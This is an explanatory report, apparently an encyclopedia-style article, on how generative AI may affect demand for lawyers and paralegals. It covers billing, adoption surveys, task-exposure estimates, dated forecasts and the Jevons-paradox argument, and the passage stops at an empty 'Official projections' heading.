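# Demand for lawyers and paralegals since generative AI

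## How legal work is organised, paid for and counted

Lawyers advise clients and represent them in disputes and transactions, and much of what they produce is text, such as contracts, court filings, memos and letters. Paralegals do legal tasks under a lawyer's supervision without a licence to practise. In November 2022 the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that drafts and summarises text, and law firms, companies and members of the public soon began to use it and its successors for legal work. Economists and lawyers disagree about what this will do to demand for the two occupations. Some of the disagreement is about the technology, but a good deal of it is about who does which task in a law firm, how the client pays, and what people mean by "demand".

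The United States had about 864,800 jobs for lawyers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers*. Only 51% were in the legal services industry, the statistical category for law firms and similar businesses. Another 19% were in local, state or federal government, and 12% of lawyers were self-employed. Many of the rest are in-house lawyers, employed by a company or other organisation. Paralegals are more concentrated in legal services, which has 74% of their 376,200 jobs, according to the Bureau's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. The Bureau's latest figures put median pay in May 2025 at $159,670 for lawyers and $62,890 for paralegals.

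### One dispute and one contract

Suppose a manufacturer refuses to pay for a batch of faulty parts and the supplier sues. The manufacturer's in-house lawyer hires a law firm, and one of its partners, who own the firm and share its profits, takes the case. The partner judges the chances of winning, decides the strategy, tells the client what the case will cost, and later negotiates a settlement or argues at trial. Associates, the salaried lawyers below partner, research how courts have treated similar warranty clauses and draft the filings. A paralegal collects the purchase orders and inspection records, schedules witness interviews, files papers with the court and handles the exhibits if there is a trial. A legal secretary formats documents, sends out letters and keeps the calendar of deadlines.

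These jobs overlap in practice. O*NET OnLine's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, the US government's task list for the occupation, includes managing attorneys' calendars. A paralegal in a small firm may work on a case from beginning to end, while one in a large firm may work on only a single phase.

Early in the case the lawyers go through both sides' documents to establish the facts and decide what is relevant, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Careers in law firms* describes. In a large commercial dispute that can mean hundreds of thousands of emails, and clients do not like paying associates to read them. Mondaq's *Electronic Discovery & Information Governance Tip of the Month* sketches the usual answer: the client's top in-house lawyer tells the firm to get contract attorneys through an outside vendor, as fast and as cheaply as possible. ("Contract" here refers to temporary employment.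 These people review all sorts of documents, not only contracts.)

One such reviewer, a qualified lawyer named Lola, sued the firm Skadden for overtime pay, which US law does not guarantee to practising lawyers. Lola sorted documents into categories and redacted parts of them under protocols that other people had written. In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, a federal appeals court let the claim go ahead because, on the complaint's account, Lola had "provided services that a machine could have provided". Orrick's *Lawyers Entitled to Overtime Pay?* points out that the court was ruling only on whether to dismiss the complaint and had not decided whether Lola had in fact used legal judgment.

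If the same manufacturer buys a smaller company, the partner negotiates who bears which risk. Associates read the target's leases, loans and customer contracts, looking for clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft the purchase agreement, usually starting from the text of an earlier deal. If the target has thousands of contracts, the firm may again bring in temporary reviewers. Paralegals assemble corporate records and signature pages for the closing, and secretaries keep the successive drafts in order. The in-house lawyer may handle a routine contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, without involving the law firm.

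Research, drafting, contract review, document review, summaries and filings all have text as their main input and output, and this report calls them document-based legal work. People at every rank do some of it, though partners do less than associates, and it is nobody's entire job. O*NET lists 14 tasks for paralegals, and on a generous reading about six of them are mainly document work; the others include meeting clients, organising exhibits and coordinating the office. This count doesn't measure hours, and a paralegal at a large firm might spend most of the week on two of the six.

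### Hours, fixed fees and leverage

Most business clients pay by the hour. Each lawyer and paralegal records the time spent on a matter, and the firm multiplies it by an hourly rate. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) finds that 90% of legal spending is still billed under standard hourly arrangements. That figure comes from billing data on corporate legal departments, so it does not cover work such as family wills or injury cases in which the lawyer takes a share of the winnings. In 2025 the average standard rate for a lawyer passed $1,000 an hour at Am Law 100 firms (the 100 US firms with the highest revenue) and was around $600 at the other firms in the data.

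Under a fixed fee, the client and the firm agree on one price for the whole job. The type of fee affects who benefits when a tool saves time. A brief that takes ten hours at $600 an hour costs the client $6,000. If software cuts the work to five hours, the hourly bill falls to $3,000 and the client keeps the saving, unless the firm raises its rate. With a fixed fee of $6,000, the firm keeps the saving, at least until the next negotiation.

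Hourly billing also explains why firms like to have many associates per partner, a ratio the industry calls leverage. In an invented but plausible example, an associate bills 1,800 hours at $600 an hour and brings in $1.08 million. If salary, benefits, office space and support come to $500,000, the partners are left with $580,000, less whatever the firm writes off or fails to collect. Three such associates add about $1.7 million to what a partner earns from personal billings. 3 Geeks and a Law Blog (2010) argued that once a firm counts partners' pay as a cost, partner hours usually make little profit and most of the profit comes from associate hours.

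There is more to leverage than a mark-up on junior labour. Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, treat the law firm as a way to spread scarce expertise. In their model a lawyer's skill is the share of client problems that the lawyer can solve. A partner who works alone has only one person's time to apply that skill to. A partner with *n* associates can leave them the routine problems and step in on the hard ones, so that the whole team produces at the partner's level of skill. Coordination eats some of the time. The partner's income is then

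*v* × (*n* + 1)^θ − *w* × *n* − *c*

where *v* is the market value of the partner's skill per unit of time, θ is a number between 0 and 1 that captures the coordination loss, *w* is an associate's pay and *c* is overhead. Take a partner worth 100 per unit of time and three associates who would each be worth 50 alone. Working separately they produce 250. If θ is 0.8, the team of four has about three units of productive time, all of it worth 100, and produces about 303. Garicano and Hubbard estimated the real gain from US census data on thousands of law offices and found that the hierarchy raises lawyers' output by at least 30%.

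The estimate predates generative AI. In the model, associates are valuable to a partner because they handle routine problems that the partner would otherwise have to deal with. Software that handles those problems could replace associates or let each of them handle more.

### What the software does with a legal document

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. When it is given a lease and asked to list the tenant's repair duties, it splits the lease and the instruction into short fragments called tokens, turns each token into a string of numbers, and computes how the tokens relate to one another across the whole document. It then generates an answer one token at a time, choosing each token based on the lease, the instruction and the answer so far. This works well for summarising, comparing and redrafting text the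 model has been given. It is riskier for questions about law outside that text, because the model can produce a plausible name and citation for a case that does not exist.

The AI products that lawyers use differ in what they add to the underlying model. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT works from the user's text and the patterns the model learned in training, sometimes with a web search added. A legal research tool such as Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel first searches a database of cases and statutes, then puts the passages it finds into the model's input and returns an answer with links that a lawyer can check. This reduces invented citations but does not guarantee that a real case supports the point. A legal agent carries out many such steps in sequence. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) gives the example of an agent that researches the law, drafts a document,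 identifies pitfalls and revises the draft without step-by-step human guidance. An agent therefore takes on something closer to the assignment a partner would give an associate, whereas a chatbot might speed up one of the associate's tasks.

Texas attorneys who use AI are more likely to use ChatGPT (63%) than Westlaw or CoCounsel (30%), the most popular legal-specific option, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026). Only 15% of respondents to the Thomson Reuters survey, which also covers tax, risk and government professionals, said early in 2026 that their organisation used AI agents.

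### Uptake since 2022

The first large deployment was at Allen & Overy, a London-based firm. It began testing Harvey, a legal platform built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, and announced on 15 February 2023 that it would offer the tool to more than 3,500 lawyers in 43 offices. Morris (2023), in *A major international law firm is using an A.I. chatbot*, reported that the firm's lawyers were using it to draft merger agreements. In its statement, *A&O announces exclusive launch partnership with Harvey* (2023), Allen & Overy called Harvey a "game-changer" and said that around 3,500 lawyers had put about 40,000 queries to it during the trial. That is roughly 11 queries each over some three months, which looks more like trying out a tool than changing how they work. The firm also said that a lawyer had to review the output carefully.

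The most useful figures for the profession as a whole come from a quarterly survey of US adults aged 18 to 64, from which Bick, Blandin and Deming publish two series. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives the share of people in legal occupations who use generative AI for their job. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* gives the share of all legal work hours that it saves. To estimate the savings, the researchers ask people who used AI in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and count everyone else as saving nothing.

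| Quarter | Legal workers using generative AI at work | Share of legal work hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 17.4% | no figure |
| Q4 2024 | 19.7% | 0.4% |
| Q1 2025 | 47.7% | 2.3% |
| Q2 2025 | 63.5% | 3.2% |
| Q3 2025 | 59.8% | 6.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 67.4% | 4.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 65.1% | 2.6% |
| Q2 2026 | 53.3% | 3.5% |

Changes from one quarter to the next are unreliable because the samples are small. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying survey, which has about 5,000 respondents a wave, of whom around 3,500 have jobs and a usable occupation. Legal occupations make up a little over 1% of US employment, so each figure in the table is probably based on about 40 people. At that sample size, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 15 percentage points either way. The drop from 65% to 53% in the latest quarter could easily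 be noise, but the rise from under 20% in late 2024 to more than half in every quarter since spring 2025 is too large to be explained that way.

The hours series is more relevant to employment, and its values are small. A saving of 3.5% is about 1.4 hours in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users, or perhaps two and a half hours for each user. In the first quarter of 2026, legal workers reported saving 2.6% of their hours, barely more than the 2.2% that Bick and colleagues found for all US workers. These are people's own guesses, and the top answer is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saved 15 hours is recorded the same way as someone who saved five. If the heaviest users are saving whole days, the series will understate their savings.

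Surveys of lawyers alone give similar results on AI use. The ABA Journal reported that the American Bar Association found 30% of lawyers using AI in 2024, with 46% at firms of 100 or more attorneys and 18% among those practising alone. In Texas the share rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (Penton, 2026) reports that 70% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least weekly. These figures may be too high, because people who answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than those who don't.

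Figures for organisations are lower than those for individuals, and they measure whether the employer has adopted a tool. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025) reports that 26% of legal organisations were using generative AI in 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. A lawyer who uses a ChatGPT account at a firm that has bought no AI tools would count as a user in a survey of individuals but not in a survey of organisations.

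### Four things called demand

In law-firm reports, "demand" usually means hours. Thomson Reuters defines it as total billable hours worked and takes its figures from 184 large and midsize US firms, so the data exclude solo practitioners and in-house departments. By this definition, a tool that lets an associate finish a contract in half the time reduces demand, even if the client sends the next contract to the same firm. "Productivity" in these reports means billable hours per lawyer, so saving time can lower that too.

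Economists more often mean jobs, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts in two ways. Its monthly payroll series covers the legal services industry and is the most up to date, but Mehta explains in *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone* that it cannot show how many of the jobs belong to lawyers or paralegals or how many are entry-level. Besides lawyers, law firms employ people in more than 100 occupations, including bookkeepers and computer support staff. The series also leaves out in-house and government lawyers, so when a bank hires an associate from a law firm, the series records one fewer job even though the number of lawyers hasn't changed. The bureau's counts by occupation include these lawyers but come out less often. The official classification also puts legal secretaries under office support, outside the "legal occupations" group. They held 156,300 jobs in 2024, according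 to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The National Association for Law Placement tracks where each graduating class of new lawyers finds work.

Spending is the money clients pay. Law-firm reports approximate it with "fees worked", which is billable hours multiplied by the worked rate, the hourly price agreed with the client. The Census Bureau's services surveys measure the revenue of legal businesses, and the national accounts include household spending on legal services. None of these measures includes what a company spends on its own legal department.

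These measures can easily move in different directions. Suppose a company sends a law firm 100 contracts a year, each taking ten hours at $600 an hour. The firm then adopts an AI tool that cuts the work to four hours per contract, and raises its rate to $700 an hour. Because each contract now costs less, the company sends 150. The firm's hours fall by 40% and the company's spending falls by 30%, but the number of contracts lawyers handle rises by 50%. Whether anyone loses a job depends on whether the firm can find other work for its associates.

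Unmet need is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody does the work and so there are no invoices or timesheets to count. Examples include a tenant who faces eviction without a lawyer and a small business that signs a lease without reading it. The main US evidence comes from household surveys, such as those of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid and asks low-income people what legal problems they had and whether they got help. Court records of people who appear without a lawyer give a partial check, but they miss everyone who never went to court. Unmet need becomes paid work for lawyers only if the price falls far enough for people to buy legal help, and if they buy it from a lawyer.

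## The view that most document-based legal work will be automated

The most pessimistic forecast for lawyers is that software will soon do most document-based legal work and that clients will stop paying people for it. Its best-known advocate is Richard Susskind, a British academic who has written about law and computers for 45 years. Some technology executives agree with him but expect it to happen much sooner.

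### The case for it

Law is mostly text. A language model can take in a lease, a statute or ten years of emails and return a memo or a contract, all in the same form a lawyer would use, so automating this work doesn't require robots.

The models have also improved quickly. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, March 2023) asked human raters and GPT-4 which work tasks AI could speed up. The instructions described a model that had no information about the past year and could handle about 2,000 words at a time, fewer than many commercial leases contain. In a similar exercise, the instructions in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) described an assistant that plans its own work, browses the web and operates the user's office software. Running such a system over a contract costs little compared with an associate at $600 an hour, and people who hold this view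 expect the price to keep falling.

If the software is good and cheap, clients can use it themselves, and those who only want to stay out of legal trouble may not care whether a human was involved. Susskind argued at the end of 2023, in Legal IT Insider's *The market will show no loyalty to the traditional way of working*, that law firms' toughest new competitor is a client equipped with AI. He also thinks lawyers overestimate how much clients like them. In ABA Journal's *The Modern Law Library*, he describes "not-us thinking", the habit of believing that AI will transform every profession except one's own.

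Lawyers often respond by listing things they do that software can't, such as arguing before a judge. Susskind calls this reasoning "deeply flawed" in Legal Futures' *Susskind: Machines will replace lawyers if they deliver better outcomes*. Clients want an outcome, and a machine may reach it by another route. The manufacturer with the faulty parts wants its money back, and if an online system can get the supplier to pay, the software doesn't need to be able to argue in court.

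Susskind has a similar answer to what he calls the "killer objection", the claim by lawyers that their judgement will protect them. According to Rose (2026), in *Susskind: Judgement will not save lawyers from march of AI*, he thinks this confuses process with outcome. Humans use judgement to deal with uncertainty, and machines deal with it by drawing on far more data than any lawyer's personal experience. In his view, whether machines exercise judgement is therefore beside the point.

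That argument works as a reply to people who think the machine's advice must be worse. It works less well for a board deciding whether to settle a large claim, because the directors may also want someone to be accountable if the advice is wrong. Susskind accepts that clients might still seek out the best lawyers in critical situations, and that society may value human involvement in criminal cases for its own sake.

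### How to build an exposure estimate

The percentages that circulate with this view are mostly exposure estimates. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually start from the O*NET task lists and rate every task. Eloundou and colleagues gave a task 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality, ½ if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. They then weighted the tasks and added them up:

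exposure = *s*₁ × *r*₁ + *s*₂ × *r*₂ + …

where *s* is a task's share of the job and *r* is its rating. Here is the sum for an invented paralegal, using shares of working time as the weights.

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and routine filings | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Legal research | 20% | ½ | 0.10 |
| Sorting and summarising documents | 20% | ½ | 0.10 |
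| Meeting clients and witnesses | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Organising exhibits, helping at trial | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.50 |

Research gets a weight of only ½ because a 2023 chatbot could not search a database of cases. The ½ is a convention, not a measurement. This paralegal's exposure is 30% if software that nobody has built yet counts for nothing, and 70% if it counts in full. Eloundou and colleagues published all three versions and mostly used the one with ½.

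These numbers measure exposure to AI, not the share of work that disappears. A task is rated 1 if the time it takes falls by at least half, so at 70% exposure the paralegal might save as little as 35% of the week. The saving would be 70% if the software did the tasks entirely, which is probably what a newspaper reader would assume from "70% of paralegal work exposed to AI".

The results also depend on how tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O*NET labels "core" twice the weight of supplemental ones, while Mouchel and colleagues used estimates of working time. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) takes an unweighted average of the 2023 task scores and gets 74% for computer and mathematical occupations. Anthropic's *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026) weights the same scores by time and employment and gets 94%.

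### The legal figures since 2023

The most famous estimate for legal work comes from a March 2023 Goldman Sachs report by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, which put exposure to AI automation at 44% for legal occupations, 46% for office and administrative support and 25% for the US economy as a whole. They rated general work activities rather than individual legal tasks, picking 13 of the 39 listed in O*NET, such as "getting information" and "processing information", and assuming that AI could do each of them up to difficulty level 4 on a seven-point scale.

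The scale gives some strange results for law. Working out how foreign tax laws apply to US exports is a level 4 example, which AI could do, but studying international tax laws and ruling on a complicated motion in court are both level 6, so AI couldn't do either. 3 Geeks and a Law Blog (2023) complained that the bank's description of its method was "cryptically vague" and that it was unclear which jobs the "legal profession" included.

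The bank also used a rule of thumb to translate its estimates for tasks into effects on jobs. For illustration, it assumed that AI would probably replace workers in occupations with at least 50% exposure and help workers in those with 10% to 49%. The data do not show that employers stop needing a worker at 50%.

Goldman published new estimates in August 2025, and Artificial Lawyer's *Updated, Around 17% of Legal Jobs At AI Risk* (2025) calculated a figure for law from one of the charts. The site read the chart as putting 0.14% of all US employment at risk in law, or about 228,000 people, and divided that number by the American Bar Association's count of 1,322,000 lawyers to get 17%. This is the site's calculation, not Goldman's, and the site had already misread the chart once that morning. The figure doesn't show that the risk has fallen from the earlier 44%, which was a share of tasks rather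 than jobs.

Mouchel and colleagues calculate that Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores average 0.49 across legal occupations and 0.53 for paralegals. On the widest 2023 measure, GPT-4 rated legal secretaries and 85 other occupations 100% exposed. The human raters knew OpenAI's models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, which Eloundou and colleagues admit could bias the raters' judgements. Human and GPT-4 scores matched only about two-thirds of the time on the middle measure.

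Felten, Raj and Seamans ranked law higher. They matched AI's abilities to those each occupation needs, and their 2023 list ranked legal services as the industry most exposed to language models, as John Flood, a professor of law and society, recounts for LSI.

The newest successor to the 2023 scores is the November 2026 index by Mouchel and colleagues. Seven AI models each rated 18,796 combinations of occupation and task after reading news and research about what current systems can do. They split each task into parts and based the rating on the part that takes the most time. The researchers then weighted the models' answers to fit actual use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Compared with the 2023 scores, exposure fell in 20 of the 22 major occupational groups, but it rose from 0.49 to 0.60 in law and from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals.

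A likely reason is that lawyers can now buy software that was hypothetical in 2023. One example, which Eloundou and colleagues described as needing extra development, is a program that summarises all the cases in an area of law and writes research memos. A task that once scored half a point may therefore now score a full point.

At the minimum time saving, the 0.86 means that AI could free roughly 43% of a paralegal's hours. Fitting the index to Claude use raises the relative exposure of the office work that Claude's users do, and Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unfitted version for measuring what AI can do. They had no human experts check the ratings, and they warn against reading exposure as a forecast of job losses.

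Raters can disagree widely. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 applied the 2023 rules to the same tasks. They agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and average exposure across the economy ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* got much closer agreement between models with a different set of rules, so the 2023 wording may be partly responsible. Still, the choice of rater alone could explain a ten-point difference between two published legal figures.

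Actual use is well below any of these estimates. Anthropic found that Claude covered 33% of computer and mathematical tasks, although 94% looked feasible, and it gives representing clients in court as an example of a task AI still cannot do. Claude's logs probably understate legal use in particular, because lawyers also have specialised products and the Texas attorneys who use AI mostly use ChatGPT.

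### Forecasts with dates

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has made a prediction with a deadline, so it can be checked against events in a way that an exposure score can't. Fortune (2026) reported on 13 February that Suleyman had told the Financial Times in an interview that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all" professional tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him more fully. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said that most of their tasks at a computer will be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means between February and August 2027.

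Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, but Fortune reported it as a prediction about people, writing that law and business graduates had 18 months until they were out of luck. Suleyman has a commercial interest in the forecast because his employer, Microsoft, sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work.

The forecast is both that models will reach human level on most legal tasks by August 2027 and that firms will fully automate those tasks by then. Models could reach that level while firms go on using people for the work, and firms are still a long way from full automation. Even allowing for some undercounting, the 3.5% of hours that legal workers reported saving in the second quarter of 2026 would have to rise more than tenfold in little over a year.

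*‘Autocomplete on steroids’* (Robbie, 2026) collects scornful reactions from Australian lawyers, many of whom insisted that the core of their work was far beyond any machine. Susskind would presumably call that not-us thinking, though he doesn't share Suleyman's timetable either. He argues in Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ’s tech adviser as he predicts AI future* that most short-term predictions about AI and law overstate its effect and most long-term ones understate it. He thought the legal world would not be "turned on its head" within a couple of years but could be by 2030.

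Susskind's most drastic forecast, published in The Times and quoted in the Law Gazette, is that there will be "little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035" if the leaders of most AI companies are right about the speed of progress. People who repeat the forecast tend to leave out that condition.

Susskind was more definite in a new edition of his 1996 book *The Future of Law*, published in September 2026. Rose reports that Susskind expects generative AI to be reliable for most practical purposes by the early 2030s, with most systems needing no human supervision. He thinks keeping a person in the loop will more likely make the results worse. He says many elite firms privately see AI as a way to raise profits under the old pyramid of partners and associates, but expects this to work only in the short term. After that, he expects people who aren't lawyers to handle their own legal affairs,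 and the legal businesses that do well to be the ones that build the systems.

In an April 2026 speech, an English judge predicted that machines would inform or decide many disputes, perhaps eventually including large ones (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). Calculating personal injury damages, for example, is close to mechanical once a system has every relevant recent case. But the judge thought that lawyers and judges would remain, in different roles, partly because humans would still be needed to develop legal principles.

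| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Deadline | Tasks or jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susskind, The Times | about 2025 | Little work left for traditional lawyers, if AI leaders are right about the pace | 2035 | Jobs, by implication |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | AI fully automates most of lawyers' computer-based tasks | February to August 2027 | Tasks |
| English judge | April 2026 | Machines inform or decide many disputes, but lawyers remain | None | Both |
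| Susskind, new edition | September 2026 | AI is reliable for most purposes, and most systems need no supervision | Early 2030s | Tasks; the effect on jobs has no date |

### Earlier predictions and what followed

The best reason to doubt these forecasts is the record of similar ones. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had experts judge whether machines could take over certain occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of automation, the highest of the outside estimates that Hatzius and colleagues compare with their own. Employers have since cut nowhere near that share of jobs. Anthropic cites another well-known estimate, that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

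Susskind published a book called *The End of Lawyers?* in 2008, and almost 17 years later the Law Gazette pointed out that there were more lawyers than ever. In 2017, *The robots are taking over, and the legal profession is not immune*, on the UK Human Rights Blog, reported his prediction that systems would take over the document review that kept junior lawyers busy. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, published scenarios before ChatGPT in which UK legal employment had already peaked in 2016 and a "savage reduction" in full-time jobs would follow by 2050.

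This record is less damning than it looks. The 2050 deadline is a long way off, the 2008 title was phrased as a question, and some people may have lost work to software even though the number of lawyers grew. Susskind's main claim in 1996 was only that technology would transform legal practice, and he now calls it "rather self-evident and prosaic", according to Practice Source's *OUP To Republish 30 Yr Ed of Susskind’s, THE FUTURE OF LAW*. He has a point, but the claim was so broad that it would have been hard to get wrong.

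Firms can keep paying people for work that a machine could do. Skadden's document reviewers did such work, if the complaint in Lola's overtime case was accurate.

People who expect near-total automation reply that the software is now different in kind. Hatzius and colleagues describe earlier machine learning as a set of specialised tools, each trained on its own data for a task such as classifying text or making a statistical prediction. Such a tool could mark an email as relevant to a lawsuit, but an associate still had to read the relevant emails, work out the order of events, research the law and draft the motion. A current agent can attempt all of these in sequence. An associate who lost one task to the old software could spend more time on the next, but the new software may be able to do that task too.

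Some evidence suggests that the two waves threaten different work. Eloundou and colleagues found a slightly negative relationship between their scores and Frey and Osborne's after controlling for several other measures. The jobs that looked most automatable in 2013 were, if anything, a little less exposed to language models, so the failure of the older forecast is little evidence that the new one will fail.

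*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) tries to measure exposure to AI agents directly, with projections for 236 occupations in 2027. Financial and legal occupations score highest because so much of their work follows a bounded digital process. The scores are still moderate. Judges are among the 20 most exposed occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area, but their score is below 0.5 because handling exceptions, regulation and dealing with people all lower it.

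Mistakes also accumulate when an agent chains tasks together. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and never catches its own errors, it will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A lawyer can check the work, but checking uses up some of the time saved. Suppose a research memo takes ten hours by hand. If the agent drafts it in ten minutes and the lawyer spends four hours reading the cited cases, the firm saves nearly six hours. If the checking takes nine hours, the firm saves less than one. Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the value of these models to lawyers depends on whether lawyers can trust the output without going back to the original documents. Most legal research could pass the exposure test and still need several hours of a lawyer's time per memo. Near-total automation would require lawyers to no longer need to check the output, and Susskind's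 forecast for the early 2030s depends on that happening.

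## The view that cheaper legal work keeps lawyers in demand

Many people who expect lawyers to stay busy accept that software will do much of the drafting and research. They disagree with Susskind about what clients will do when legal work gets cheaper. If a contract review that used to take ten paid hours takes only three, a company might start sending its law firm the contracts it used to sign without reading.

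### The Jevons argument

Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, expects people to buy more legal work as it gets cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this pattern with coal in 1865. Better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, which made coal power cheap enough for more industries, so Britain burned more coal. Similarly, a solo lawyer could take on a complex contract that once took too many hours to be profitable, and a family that had put off making a will might buy one.

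The economist Torsten Slok makes the same case for legal, consulting and financial services. Fortune (2026) points out that the argument holds only if the cheaper input unlocks new demand. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm with a commercial interest in the question, believes that this demand exists, because hourly rates have priced some sophisticated work out of the market. The firm expects AI to bring that work back and to give junior lawyers more to do.

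The argument also depends on people doing the extra work. When a manufacturer buys a smaller company, an AI agent may read all the leases in an hour, but someone still has to decide whether a bad lease justifies a lower price, persuade the seller to accept it and answer to the board if the advice was wrong. Lawyers also have a duty to verify what they file, whatever tool drafted it. More deals would create more of both kinds of work.

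Chang's best evidence comes from older office technology. After the Lexis database arrived in 1973, lawyers did more thorough research instead of billing fewer hours, and people came to expect that thoroughness. Word processors made legal documents longer. In 1998 the committee revising the rules of the federal appeals courts noted that computers had made the 50-page limit on briefs, which dated from the typewriter era, "virtually meaningless". In both cases the extra work came from higher standards, so it didn't depend on finding new clients.

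Some of the other precedents are weaker. Software for searching electronic documents in lawsuits created a new legal specialty and a multi-billion-dollar industry, but companies were also producing far more email at the same time, so the cost of review would probably have risen anyway. Chang also cites cash machines, which cut the number of tellers in a bank branch from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose 43%. Together, these changes would leave about 7% fewer tellers. Chang cites growth of about 123,000 teller jobs, but over a different period, 1999 to 2009.

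### Unmet need and what people would pay

Many Americans don't get enough help with their legal problems. For the Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), the research organisation NORC surveyed about 5,000 adults. PSLS's *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), a legal aid group's summary, reports that 74% of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in the previous year and 39% had five or more. Low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial problems. Unlike people accused of a crime, they generally have no right to a lawyer in civil cases, even when they could lose their home. Legal aid organisations funded by the Corporation receive nearly two million requests a year and, according to Chang, turn away 49% of them.

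None of this shows what people would pay. The Legal Services Corporation (2022) defines the justice gap as the difference between people's civil legal needs and the resources available to meet them, so a tenant with no money counts the same as one who would pay $1,000. Among people who had not sought legal help for at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. More than half did not, and some of them may not have seen the problem as a legal one or may have doubted that a lawyer would help.

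If defending an eviction takes 20 hours at $250 an hour, it costs $5,000. If AI saves 30% of the time, the price falls to $3,500, which a tenant behind on the rent still can't pay. Chang concedes that even $25 an hour may be too much for a family in poverty, and looks to legal aid instead. If AI cuts the labour cost of a tenant's case by 80%, a clinic on a fixed budget can represent five tenants for the cost of one. More tenants would get help, but the five cases would take as many lawyer hours as one did before, and the clinic would need a bigger budget to hire anyone.

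Middle-income households and small businesses are better prospects, because they have some money and often go without a lawyer. Chang says 77% of potential demand for legal services lies outside the current $437 billion market, but the source is a podcast episode from 2020. These customers can also ask a chatbot, and more people are already representing themselves in court. A lawyer who cuts the price of a will from $1,000 to $700 still competes with software that costs almost nothing.

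### How much demand has to grow

Economists measure customers' response to price with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 0.5, a 1% price cut brings in about 0.5% more business. Now suppose that AI cuts the hours per matter by 30%, the hourly rate stays the same and the client gets the whole saving. Each matter costs 0.7 times what it did. If *e* is the same at every price, the number of matters changes by a factor of 0.7^(−*e*), and since each one takes 0.7 times the hours,

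total hours change by 0.7 × 0.7^(−*e*) = 0.7^(1−*e*)

| Elasticity *e* | Number of matters | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | down 30% |
| 0.5 | up 20% | down 16% |
| 1 | up 43% | no change |
| 1.5 | up 71% | up 20% |

The Jevons paradox needs an elasticity above 1. Below that, clients buy more legal work and lawyers still work fewer hours.

Chang gives no elasticity for legal services, but does cite research on energy, where economists measure the "rebound", the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels out. A rebound of 100% equals an elasticity of 1. In a 2016 review, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner found typical rebounds of 20% to 40%, plus another 20% to 30% in oil markets once lower demand had brought down the oil price. If legal work had a rebound of 20% to 40%, a 30% saving in hours per matter would reduce total hours by 18% to 24%. Even with a 70% rebound, total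 hours would fall by 9%. Law may well differ from energy, but the energy figures give little support to the paradox.

The result also depends on whether firms pass the saving on to clients. A firm that charges $600 an hour could raise its rate to about $857 and keep the price of each matter the same. Clients would then have no reason to send more work, and hours would fall by the full 30% at any elasticity. If the firm kept half the saving, the price of each matter would fall by 15%. Hours would then drop by 11% even with an elasticity of 1.5, and would stay level only if the elasticity were about 2.2.

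Chang also predicts that lawyers who use AI well will command higher hourly rates. They might, but higher rates would offset some of the price cut that is supposed to bring in new clients. *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records. Will the Surge Continue?* (Brown, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel in which 59% of companies had seen no clear savings from outside lawyers' use of AI.

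A constant elasticity is also a poor guide to very large price cuts. If AI removed 90% of the hours and *e* stayed at 1.5, clients would bring about 32 times as many matters. Companies might want that much more contract review, but people would not need that many more divorces. Elasticity probably falls as the most obvious unmet needs are met, so growth in demand could offset the first 30% saving but not the next.

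### Official projections

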